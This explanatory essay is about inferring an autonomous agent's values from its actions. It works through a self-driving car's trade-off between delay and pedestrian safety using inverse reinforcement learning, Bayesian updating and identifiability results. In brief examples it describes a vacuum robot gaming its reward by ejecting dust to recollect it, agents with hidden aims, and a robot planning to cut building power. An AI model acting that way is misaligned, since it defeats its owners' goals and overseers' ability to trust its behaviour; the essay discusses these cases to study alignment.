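# Inferring an AI agent's intentions from its actions, and why checking its values depends on it

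## What an agent's actions can tell us about its values

Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, household robots and software agents act without a person choosing each step. People who want to check whether such a system acts on values they share can seldom look up its values, and usually have only a record of what it did. They have to infer from those actions what the system was aiming at, and then how much weight it gives to one thing, such as a pedestrian's safety, compared with another, such as arriving on time. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have all studied this kind of inference, though some of them doubt that it is necessary.

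An agent's values are hard to infer from its actions because different causes can produce the same action. For example, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is about to cross. Slowing down would delay it by a few seconds. The car keeps its speed and passes close by, and nobody gets hurt. At least four explanations fit what a bystander would see. The car may give safety little weight against delay. It may have failed to detect the pedestrian. It may have been unable to brake in time, for instance because the road was wet. Or it may have followed a setting that its maker chose, such as holding the speed limit unless somebody has already stepped off the kerb.

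| Explanation | Repair | What the car would do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It gives safety little weight against delay | Change the weights, or retrain the car | Pass fast wherever slowing costs time; slow down when it has time to spare |
| It did not detect the pedestrian | Improve the sensors or the perception software | Slow for people in plain view; miss others in similar light or behind similar obstacles, late or not |
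| It could not brake in time | Repair brakes or tyres, or lower the approach speed | Slow down on dry roads and with longer warning |
| It followed its maker's setting | The maker changes the setting | Behave alike at every crosswalk the setting covers; cars with another setting behave differently |

It is hard to tell these explanations apart from a single pass, but further passes can separate them, provided something relevant changes from one pass to the next. If the car slows for pedestrians whenever it has time to spare, poor detection becomes an unlikely explanation, because a car that cannot detect people misses them whether or not it is late.

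The explanations can also overlap. A car may have been unable to stop on the wet road because of the speed it chose two hundred metres earlier, and it may have chosen that speed because it gives safety little weight. A maker's setting may itself be a low weight on safety, in which case the car does give safety little weight, because a person decided that it should.

### Terms

A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations an agent passes through and the actions it takes. For example, the agent holds its speed when a pedestrian is fifty metres ahead, holds it again at thirty metres, and so on past the crosswalk. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, including situations nobody has observed. The bystander wants to know the policy but has seen only one trajectory.

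Researchers commonly describe the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model made of states, actions and the probabilities that actions lead to particular new states. The action "brake" is less likely to lead to the state "stopped in time" on a wet road than on a dry one. So a car that could not stop and a car that would not stop have different MDPs, and they may have the same values.

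A *reward function* represents those values formally by giving each outcome a numerical score. At the crosswalk, the two features of the outcome that matter most are collision risk and delay, and the *trade-off weight* is how much the agent counts one against the other. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of estimating a reward function from behaviour.

The word "reward" has a second, confusing use. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, follows the standard textbook in treating that signal as what defines the agent's goal. But the trained agent may still aim at something else. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares this to evolution, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness, even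 though it would be wrong to say that a human being is trying to maximise it. A reward function that describes the car's choices may therefore differ from the one its engineers used in training.

An agent's *intention* is the outcome it acts to bring about. A *foreseen side effect* is an outcome the agent expects from its action but does not act to bring about. If a car detects a pedestrian and speeds anyway to arrive sooner, the danger to the pedestrian is a foreseen side effect. If the car steers at the pedestrian, the harm is its intention. Neither description implies that the car has feelings or experience. How to define the distinction precisely for a machine is disputed.

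*Value alignment* here means that an agent's choices are good according to the reward function of the humans it is judged against. The field has no settled definition. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and in some papers missing. They propose treating value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents. That suits designing a system over many years, but a tester who has to decide whether a car passed or failed needs a condition to check.

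### Whose intention?

In writing on alignment, "intention" usually means a human's intention. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a thesis on mobile robots, uses the word for the intentions of the robot's operators or owners and calls whatever the robot itself pursues its "internal objectives". In one of its examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust might start ejecting the dust to collect it again. The owner intends the floor to be clean, but the robot's intention, in the sense defined above, is to collect dust. Saying that "the robot departed from the intention" therefore refers to the owner's intention and doesn't specify what the robot was pursuing.

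Christiano defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers only motives. An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that H prefers them to oranges still counts as aligned, because the assistant was trying to please H. By the same reasoning, a car that tries to protect pedestrians but overlooks one is aligned but defective. Christiano concedes that it is not quite clear how to apply "intention" or "motive" to an AI system. He also finds "what H wants" unclear, and considers that the worse problem.

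Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, divides that human half into six possible targets. Suppose the passenger tells the car to get to the station as fast as it can.

- **Instructions.** The car does what the passenger literally said and passes the pedestrian at full speed. Gabriel compares such literalism to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.
- **Expressed intentions.** The car does what the passenger meant, presumably fast driving within ordinary limits. But people can intend harmful or ill-informed things, and a system that acts at great speed cannot wait for somebody to form an intention about every case.
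- **Revealed preferences.** The car drives the way the passenger's own conduct suggests the passenger likes. Here Gabriel notes that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and that behaviour gives little information about situations people rarely meet, emergencies among them.
- **Informed preferences.** The car does what the passenger would want if rational and fully informed. A rational and informed passenger may still be indifferent to pedestrians.
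- **Interests.** The car does what is objectively good for the passenger. It then needs some further rule for weighing the passenger's good against the pedestrian's.
- **Values.** The car does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

Gabriel prefers the last of these, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. The observer's verdict on the same car depends on which of the six they choose. A passenger late for a train may have wanted the fast pass that the town's residents would condemn. Before applying any of these standards, the observer at the kerb has to work out separately what the car was aiming at.

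Gabriel's two objections to revealed preferences concern an AI system that studies people, but they apply equally when people study an AI system. The car's record at crosswalks also fits many reward functions and contains few emergencies.

### What knowledge of the agent's aim is good for

The first reason to infer the car's aims is to predict its behavior. The tester has seen the car at perhaps a few hundred crosswalks and must decide whether to let it drive past all the others. A list of past actions does not by itself show what the car will do in a new case. An account of what the car is aiming at, and what it will sacrifice for that, is one way to connect the two. If the car passes fast because it gives safety little weight, the tester should also expect trouble near cyclists and at school gates, where nobody has tested it, whereas if low sun was the cause, the tester should expect trouble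 at sunset and hardly any at noon.

Choosing how to fix a harmful agent also depends on knowing what it was trying to do, and a wrong guess can make matters worse. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. Making a system more capable addresses incompetence, but may add to the danger if the system is competently pursuing the wrong thing. In the paper's example, language models that made fewer false statements would spread less misinformation, yet researchers who worry about systems with hidden aims may object to the improvement unless specific countermeasures accompany it. The argument is conceptual and was not tested by experiment, but it also applies to self-driving cars. Better sensors fix a car that overlooks pedestrians, but they would let a car that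 gives pedestrians little weight judge the gap more finely and pass closer.

Criminal law also assigns responsibility differently to a driver who knew of a risk and took it than to one who never noticed it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that recklessness requires the accused to have been aware of a possible risk and acted anyway, while an outside standard determines whether the risk was acceptable. Criminal offences often require at least recklessness, whereas harm through negligence usually leads to a civil claim. In the crosswalk example, the car that detected the pedestrian and kept its speed most closely resembles the first driver, and the car that detected nobody most closely resembles the second.

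Some legal scholars want to apply the distinction to machines. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for a culpable mental state, just as courts infer a person's or a company's intent from patterns of conduct. One of its examples is a system whose reward function somebody explicitly designed to get around copyright protection. That design would count as direct evidence of specific intent, but it is evidence about the designers at least as much as about the system, so the example again mixes the two senses of "intention". In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when AI conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal doctrine, which they think doesn't require making the system a legal person.

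### The case for looking only at behaviour and results

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale reject this approach. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, so rules that base liability on intention might leave nobody liable for the harm. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and deploy it to objective standards such as reasonable care. Courts consider a human defendant's state of mind partly to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the fear he was causing, because a looser rule could frighten people out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin think this reason doesn't apply to programs, which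 have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened.

Many engineers take the same approach without arguing for it. Jha and colleagues find three concepts of alignment in the technical literature, two of which concern a system's outputs. One is whether the system reliably does the task people give it, and the other is whether its outputs create or worsen harmful social trends in the setting where people use it. Only the third concept concerns what the system is optimising for. The first two make sense because people can inspect outputs, and because the pedestrian's injuries would be the same under all four explanations.

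Ayres and Balkin's proposal seems to me hard to fault as a rule about who pays, but it doesn't help solve the engineer's problem.

A company that must pay for a collision still has to find out why the car did not slow down, or it will have to pay for more collisions. The liability standard also depends on what was foreseeable, and foreseeing what a car will do at a crosswalk where nobody has tested it requires some idea of its policy.

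Anyone who knew the car's whole policy could predict its behavior without mentioning intention, but nobody knows the whole policy of a system that acts in an open world. The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann cites a recent proof by Ayushi Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. The result describes the worst case and does not rule out guarantees in narrow settings, but conditions on a public road are too varied for it to count as one.

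Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. An aligned system may cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none, just as a speeding car may hit nobody. He also thinks that human intention is too easy to reconstruct afterwards. It can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or something the user would have endorsed, so after almost any bad outcome somebody can say that it was unintended. People can then call whatever went wrong "misaligned", and no test could show that they are mistaken.

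Großmann's remedy is to fix the target beforehand. He compares this to negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. The invention might have counted as aligned given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later severely harmed society, a test based only on consequences would classify the system as misaligned decades after the invention, and nobody could say how many years to wait before applying the test. Some developers already define misalignment as departure from a target. Großmann places OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, of September 2026, among the definitions that count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not harm follows.

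In the crosswalk example, this means writing down before the drive what the car should do, such as slow to walking pace whenever someone is waiting at the kerb. A car that speeds past then fails even if nobody is hurt, while a car that slows as required meets the target even if it hits a child who runs out from behind a van. The written target gives the observer something to compare the car's behaviour with, but the speeding car fails equally under all four explanations of its behaviour, so the observer still has to work out what it was aiming at.

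*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) tries to locate where such a failure occurs in robots that take open-ended instructions. It treats misalignment as a question of what a robot should do, as opposed to what it could do, so a car with failed brakes doesn't count. *Reasoning misalignment* is a fault in the plan, which exists even before the robot moves, as when it works out how to switch off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. *Action misalignment* is a fault in carrying out an acceptable plan, as when a robot tries to pick up a bag of chips and crushes them. *Reasoning-action misalignment* is a mismatch between the robot's reasoning and its actions. The robot may make a sensible plan and act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons.

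Right action for wrong reasons is the hardest of these to catch, and Sinha and colleagues warn that such mismatches make failures difficult to anticipate and debug. A car might slow at every crosswalk in a test town because each one has a speed bump, and fail only when it reaches a crosswalk without one. To apply the categories directly, an investigator needs some access to the robot's reasoning, and a robot that writes out its plan in words provides at least a version of it. The bystander at the kerb sees only the car's movements, and has to infer its reasons from how it behaves when the bump, the light or the hurry changes.

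## Estimating how an agent weighs speed against safety

Suppose further passes have shown that the car detects pedestrians and can brake in time. The bystander still doesn't know how much delay the car accepts to lower the risk of a collision. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates this in four steps. First, the observer chooses outcome features that may matter to the agent, here delay and collision risk. Second, the observer sets up a reward function that combines these features into one score but leaves their weights open. Third, the observer predicts what an agent would do in the same situation under each candidate weighting. Fourth, the observer compares these predictions with the actual trajectory and gives more credence to the weightings that predicted it well.

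The usual reward function is a weighted sum. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, use the standard form, which written out is

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, each φ measures one feature, and each θ is that feature's weight. The formula is easy to work with, but it assumes that the agent will accept any risk if doing so saves enough time. It also cannot give weight to a feature the observer left out. If the observer omits passenger comfort, a car that slows down for that reason will look as if it were protecting pedestrians.

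### The crosswalk in numbers

The following example uses invented numbers, which keep the arithmetic easy and are not realistic. A slow passage takes 12 seconds and carries a collision risk of 0.001. A fast passage takes 8 seconds and carries a risk of 0.01. If each second of delay counts as 1, a single trade-off weight w remains:

utility = −(seconds) − w × (collision risk)

The weight w is the number of seconds of delay that the car treats as equal to one collision.

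Passing slowly is worth −12 − 0.001w, and passing fast is worth −8 − 0.01w. Going fast saves 4 seconds and adds 0.009 to the risk of a collision, so a car that always picks the better option goes fast only if 0.009w is at most 4. If it goes fast, its w is at most 4/0.009, or about 444 seconds, which means it counts a collision as no worse than about seven and a half minutes of delay.

One fast passage sets only this upper limit, so w could be 400 or zero. A different crosswalk can narrow the range. Suppose that going fast at a second crosswalk saves 1 second for the same extra risk, so the threshold there is 1/0.009, or about 111 seconds. If the car slows down at that crosswalk, the two passages together place w between 111 and 444. Watching the car go fast at the first crosswalk a hundred times would only have given the same upper limit.

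This calculation breaks down if the car goes fast on Monday and slowly on Tuesday at the same crosswalk, because only a w of exactly 4/0.009 makes both choices optimal. IRL researchers therefore often treat the agent as *noisily rational*. It chooses better options more often than worse ones, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value:

P(fast) = exp(β × U(fast)) / [exp(β × U(fast)) + exp(β × U(slow))]

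U stands for utility, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes to resemble the car that always chooses best. With the numbers of the example, the rule becomes

P(fast) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (4 − 0.009w))]

When β = 0.2, a careful car with w = 2000 goes fast with probability 0.057, because the fast passage is worse for it than the slow one by the equivalent of 14 seconds. A hasty car with w = 200 goes fast with probability 0.608. The fast passage is better for this car, but only by the equivalent of 2.2 seconds, so it still slows down about two times in five.

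The observer also needs a prior, meaning a belief about the car before it arrives. Suppose that 10% of cars are hasty and the rest are careful. Out of 1,000 cars, 100 are hasty and about 61 of those go fast. The other 900 are careful and about 52 of those go fast. So 61 of the 113 fast cars are hasty, or 54%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(hasty | fast) = (0.1 × 0.608) / (0.1 × 0.608 + 0.9 × 0.057) ≈ 0.54

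Observing one fast passage raises the probability that the car is hasty from 10% to 54%, so a tester who called every such car hasty would be wrong almost half the time.

The result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.05, choices are so erratic that one fast passage raises the probability only to 15%. With β = 1, a careful car would almost never go fast, so the same passage raises the probability above 99.99%. The observer therefore needs some idea of how consistently the car chooses before inferring much about its values from a single choice.

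### When the car passes again

Each further passage updates the estimate in the same way, starting from the result of the previous one.

| Passages observed | Probability that the car is hasty |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One slow | 4% |
| One fast | 54% |
| One fast, one slow | 33% |
| Two fast | 93% |
| Three fast | 99% |

A fast passage is stronger evidence than a slow one, because careful cars rarely go fast but hasty cars slow down fairly often. It takes nearly three slow passages to offset one fast passage.

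These figures assume that, for a car with a given weight, the outcome of each passage is independent of the others. That is often false for a machine, because software may respond identically to identical inputs. If the second passage replays the first, a careful car that went fast once will go fast again, and so will a hasty one. The second passage then can't distinguish between them, and the probability stays at 54% instead of rising to 93%.

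A shared cause has a similar effect. If a parked van hides the kerb on every pass, a careful car may go fast every time. The tester can reduce this problem by changing the light, the traffic, the pedestrian's position and the amount of time at stake. But some causes, such as a dirty camera, travel with the car, and then even passes at different crosswalks are not fully independent.

An observer who has no prior can instead use the maximum-likelihood estimate, the w that makes the record most probable. If the car goes fast on three of ten comparable passages, this estimate is about 915 seconds. But if the observer has seen only one passage and it was fast, the estimate is zero, the lowest possible value for a car that does not seek collisions. A w of zero means that the car gives collisions no weight, and one fast passage is too little evidence to conclude that.

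### From one choice to a whole drive

A car approaching a crosswalk makes many small choices, and the early ones limit the later ones. If it holds its speed at fifty metres, it may no longer be able to stop at ten. The observer therefore has to score each action by what it makes possible later as well as by its immediate reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute this longer-term value as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

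The Markov decision process gives the probabilities of the possible next situations, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of the next situation is an average over the actions available there, weighted toward the better ones. The noisily rational choice rule is the same, except that Q replaces the simple utility. The likelihood of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The algorithm starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the observed trajectories more likely.

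Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid of 25 squares, some of them puddles. The algorithm is given one path from start to goal, which misses every puddle but is one of many equally short paths. The agent may not have cared about puddles, but the path is most probable if the agent was avoiding them, so the algorithm gives puddles a lower reward than dry ground. Maximum likelihood treats what may be a coincidence as a preference, just as it treats one fast passage as complete indifference to collisions.

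The method works better with more trajectories. In a larger simulated grid, it needed about 30 before the behaviour it learned earned more reward than that of six competing methods.

The same agent may also have different weights on different days. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to reach a shop safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. They call each set of weights an "intention", though in the terms used here it is a reward function. Their method sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups and estimates a separate reward function for each group. It starts by guessing several sets of weights, then alternates between calculating the probability that each trajectory came from each set and using those probabilities to re-estimate the weights. The observer must choose the number of groups in advance.

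A single average weight for speed against safety could seriously mislead a tester if a car slows down when it has time to spare and rushes when it is late. The car would appear to take moderate risks at random, and the tester would miss that its behaviour depends on whether it is late.

### Where the car is going

In the crosswalk example, we assumed that the car's destination was known. Inferring a destination, or some other goal, from the first part of a trajectory is called *goal recognition*. Researchers normally assume the agent's weights are known when they infer its goal. In value inference, they estimate those weights, which determine what the agent will give up to reach the goal.

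Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, built a goal recogniser for automated cars and tested it in simulated traffic. They fixed the reward function beforehand, as a weighted sum of travel time, jerkiness, curvature of the path and distance to the car ahead. For each place another car might be heading, the system compares two plans. One is the best possible drive to that place from where the car first appeared. The other follows what the car has actually done so far and then continues as well as possible. The likelihood of the goal is

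L = exp(β × (reward of the second plan − reward of the first))

If a car moves to the outer lane of a roundabout and slows down, it loses time unless it is taking the next exit, so that exit becomes the more probable goal. The automated car can then enter the roundabout without waiting for the other car to leave. It completed this scenario in 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 10.9 seconds for a cautious version that always gave way. At a junction where another car was waiting to turn, the times were 7.2 and 12.9 seconds.

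Albrecht and colleagues also tried a version that acted only on the most probable goal. It was sometimes even faster, but it had collisions in 2 to 3% of runs when they made the other car behave unexpectedly, for instance by slowing as if to exit and then accelerating straight on. The version that also considered less probable goals had no collisions in those runs. The same caution applies to an estimate of 54% that a car is hasty, because a tester who treats the car as hasty ignores the 46% chance that it isn't.

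Goal recognition goes wrong if it assumes the wrong weights. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who walks either to a grocery store in the northeast or to a workplace in the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally short, and the person always takes the one through a park to the north. If the person sets off due east, a recogniser that considers only distance rates both destinations as equally likely, but anyone who knew the person always walked to the store through the park would think the workplace more likely.

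GRAIL deals with this by imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated behaviour, including any habits it contains. It learns one policy for each possible goal, then checks which policy best matches a new agent's actions. Elhadad and colleagues tested it on simulated agents in a small grid world, with two goals and a version of the park habit. Given 20 to 40% of a route, all three variants of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, while a recogniser that had learned to reach the goals by trial and error scored about 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

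The comparison favoured GRAIL because it had learned from agents with the same habit and the older recogniser had not. When the agents took the shortest path and only two goals were possible, the older recogniser did better, scoring 0.80 with 10% of the route visible, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for the GRAIL variants.

GRAIL also needs a complete list of possible goals. If an agent is heading somewhere not on the list, the method still picks one of the listed places. It also identifies only the agent's goal, not what the agent weighs. The learned policy contains the walker's preference for the park, but nobody can tell from it how many minutes the walker would give up for the park.

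Someone who wants to infer a car's values from its behavior at the crosswalk has the opposite problem. The car may slow down because it is about to turn into a parking space just beyond the crosswalk. An observer who assumes it is driving straight on will conclude that it gives safety a high weight.

### Human drivers at intersections and crosswalks

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, estimated how human drivers combine safety and progress. They used drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 with pedestrians at a crosswalk. They treated each encounter as a game, where the result of a driver's action also depends on what the others do, and looked for weights that would make the driver's actual choice the best one.

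In one illustration, a driver waits to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning would have scored −0.9 and 1. If the weights on safety and progress add up to 1, waiting was the better choice only if safety had a weight of at least 0.39. This is the same kind of limit as the 444 seconds in the invented example.

The study also tested an alternative to the weighted sum, called *satisficing*. A satisficing driver judges an option by its safety until the option is safe enough, and then by its progress. At the invented crosswalk, a car with a strict limit of 0.005 on collision risk would never take the fast passage, even to save an hour. A car that always chooses the option with the better weighted sum, using w = 2000, would take it whenever it saved more than 18 seconds. A tester who assumes the wrong rule could therefore predict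 ordinary cases correctly but be badly wrong about a car that is very late.

Sarkar and colleagues could explain every encounter with some weighted sum. The satisficing rule explained fewer, and the share depended on how much they assumed the drivers thought about each other. When they assumed that each driver responded as well as possible to the other's action, the rule explained all the crosswalk encounters, 96.9% of the roundabout encounters and 68% of the intersection encounters. When they assumed that drivers considered only the best or worst possible outcome of their own action, the rule explained about two thirds of the crosswalk encounters.

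The weighted sum's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because an observer can always explain a driver's choice between a safer option and a faster one by putting all the weight on safety or all of it on progress. The estimated weights clustered near these two extremes. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that drivers tend to weigh one objective heavily at a time, but their method may have contributed to the clustering. Among all the weights that fit a choice, it picked those under which the choice scored highest, which favours the extremes.

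As a harder test, the researchers used 80% of the encounters to learn how the weights and thresholds varied with speed and situation, and then predicted what drivers did in the rest. These estimates predicted better than fixed equal weights under every theory of drivers' reasoning they tested. The weighted sum was more accurate at the intersection and the roundabout, while the threshold rule was more accurate at the crosswalk. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that people rely on a threshold where they are being especially careful. The crosswalk sample was by far the smallest, but the result is a reason not to assume that the weighted sum applies in the situation that matters here.

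Where the estimates differed significantly with speed, faster drivers had lower safety weights and lower safety thresholds. This is consistent with faster drivers caring less about safety, but stopping is also harder at higher speeds, and the recordings can't fully separate drivers' preferences from their ability to stop.

### Weighing other people's interests

At a crosswalk, the car mostly bears the delay and the pedestrian mostly bears the risk. The trade-off weight therefore partly reflects how much the car counts somebody else's interests against its own. Psychologists measure this in people as *social value orientation*. In 2019 Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated it from the way people drive, using the formula

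utility = cos(α) × (reward to self) + sin(α) × (reward to the other driver)

At an angle α of 0°, the driver is egoistic and considers only their own reward. At 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's counts. At −45° the driver is competitive and tries to get more reward than the other driver.

The researchers used IRL to learn from human driving data what drivers find rewarding. Then they predicted a trajectory for each candidate angle and judged each angle by how closely its predicted trajectory matched the real one. They tested this on 92 merges by human drivers on US Highway 101.

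Estimating the angle continuously during the merge cut the squared error of the predicted positions by 25% compared with a model in which each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. Not all of that reduction came from social value orientation, because a model in which all drivers were egoistic but responded to one another already cut the error by 5%. Compared with that second model, estimating the angles reduced the error by about a fifth.

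In one merge, the driver in the main lane at first left no gap, and the system rated them egoistic. Three seconds later they dropped back, and the rating became more prosocial. After the other car had merged, they closed the gap and the rating returned to egoistic. Such estimates help a car predict the next few seconds, but a rating that changes this quickly seems to describe the current manoeuvre more than the driver's lasting values. An observer needs to know those lasting values to predict what the driver will do at a crosswalk next week.

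Schwarting and colleagues also checked their method on a simulated car whose angle they had set to 80°. The estimate was inaccurate and uncertain while the two cars were barely interacting. It quickly approached the true value when they had to negotiate the merge, then drifted away afterwards. The same problem arises at the invented crosswalk. If nobody is near it and both risks are zero, w drops out of the formula, and the careful and the hasty car both go fast with probability 0.69. Watching a car pass over a thousand empty crosswalks would therefore not change the observer's estimate of w.

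The automated cars in this study drove only in simulation, and the researchers chose the cars' social value orientation. The evidence from real roads is about human drivers.

### Simulated agents with known weights

With human drivers, nobody can look up the true weights to check an estimate. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by simulating agents whose weights they had chosen. They first learned how to measure each value, such as how sustainable a route is, from comparisons between routes. They then used IRL to learn how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

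A small example shows why a weight is more informative than a ranking of values. An agent cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The city route is more efficient, but the agent takes the highway because its weighted total is higher (−5.4, compared with −5.6 for the city). An observer who saw the agent take the less efficient route might wrongly conclude that it ranked sustainability first.

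In the larger test, simulated agents chose routes through a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. They weighed sustainability (measured by fuel consumption), efficiency (measured by travel time) and comfort (lower on fast roads) against one another. The learned weights reproduced the routes of all ten agents exactly, apart from ties, but the weights were sometimes wrong, as four of the agents show. The last column is the share of randomly chosen pairs of routes that the learned weights ranked as the agent would.

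| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The agent in the last row gave no weight to sustainability, but the method estimated the weight at 15%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads which save time also tend to save fuel in this network, so weight can shift from one value to the other without changing the best route. The error matters when the agent has to choose between routes it would not normally take, for instance because a road is closed.

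In a second simulation, firefighters weighed sound professional practice against saving as many people as possible, and the method recovered their weights almost perfectly. One likely reason is that their choices were noisy. They sometimes chose the second-best action, and how often they did so showed how close it came to the best. The agents on the road network always took the best route, so their choices showed which route was best but not by how much.

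Both tests gave the algorithm an easier task than a real observer would face. The simulated agents really did combine their values in a weighted sum and considered nothing else except to break ties. When it estimated the weights, the algorithm also had each agent's complete policy, whereas a real observer would have only a sample of trajectories. Even so, it sometimes attributed to an agent a value the agent did not have.

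## Why the same actions fit different values

In the simulated road network, the only reason one agent seemed to care about sustainability was that the roads that saved time also saved fuel. Its routes fitted more than one set of weights, which researchers call *unidentifiability*. Watching it drive the same routes again would not have helped. Which other observations might have helped depends on where the ambiguity comes from, and no amount of observation can resolve some kinds of ambiguity.

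### Many rewards, one policy

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. If the crosswalk car counted delay in minutes instead of seconds and its w shrank to match, or if it received 100 extra points whatever it did, it would drive exactly as before at every crosswalk. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *representational unidentifiability* and consider it superficial, because such functions express the same values in different units.

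Amin and Singh put the all-zero reward function in the same category. If every outcome is worth zero to an agent, anything it does is optimal. The all-zero function therefore fits every possible record of behavior, and no experiment can exclude it. Amin and Singh count a method as successful if it identifies the preferences of every agent that has any, whatever answer it gives for an agent that has none.

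*Experimental unidentifiability* is the kind that more environments can remove. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations predict the same paths, so the experimenter moves the walls to tell them apart. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y has some value, and the distances indicate how much compared with x.

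The same approach works for a car that always picks its best option and has a w between 111 and 444. At a crosswalk where going fast saves 2.5 seconds for the same extra risk, the car goes fast only if w is at most 278, so observing it there once cuts the range in half. Ten well-chosen crosswalks would narrow the range to less than a second. Amin and Singh prove that this kind of search works in general, and that the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision.

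Their proof assumes the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, which they admit is unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who could only build mazes by adding walls to a 10-by-10 grid, with one square worth 10 points and five worth 1. The best estimate they could get from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on some square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier studies inferred rewards from just one fixed environment.

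The all-zero function is less of a problem if the agent is noisily rational. Such an agent would choose at random if it had nothing to gain or lose, so a car that goes fast on 61% of a great many comparable passages must have some preference. But noise doesn't remove all of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, imagine an observer who knows a noisily rational agent's entire policy, including the exact probability of every action. They prove that the reward functions which produce this policy are those of the form

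r(s, a) = (1/β) × log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Here v(s) is how good it is for the agent to be in situation s, counting everything that follows. The policy doesn't reveal v, so the observer can choose any values for it and get a reward function that fits. For example, with 10 situations and 2 actions, a reward function has 20 numbers, but the policy supplies only 10 independent ones, because the two probabilities in each situation add up to 1.

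The same action can fit different values because an agent considers both the action's immediate reward and what it leads to. A car may speed past a crosswalk because it gains something from moving fast, or because it is trying to reach the next traffic light before it turns red. A tester could switch off the light and see whether the car still speeds. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent in a second environment, where the same actions have different consequences, is typically enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant. Observing the agent with a different discount factor can also be enough. The two environments have to differ substantially, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward.

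### When the car is wrong about the risk

So far the observer and the agent have agreed about what each action leads to. Suppose instead that a parked van hides most of the kerb, and that the careful car (w = 2000) therefore underestimates both collision risks tenfold. It puts the risk of a slow passage at 0.0001 and that of a fast one at 0.001. Its utilities are

slow: −12 − 2000 × 0.0001 = −12.2

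fast: −8 − 2000 × 0.001 = −10

The hasty car (w = 200) estimates the risks correctly and arrives at the same two numbers:

slow: −12 − 200 × 0.001 = −12.2

fast: −8 − 200 × 0.01 = −10

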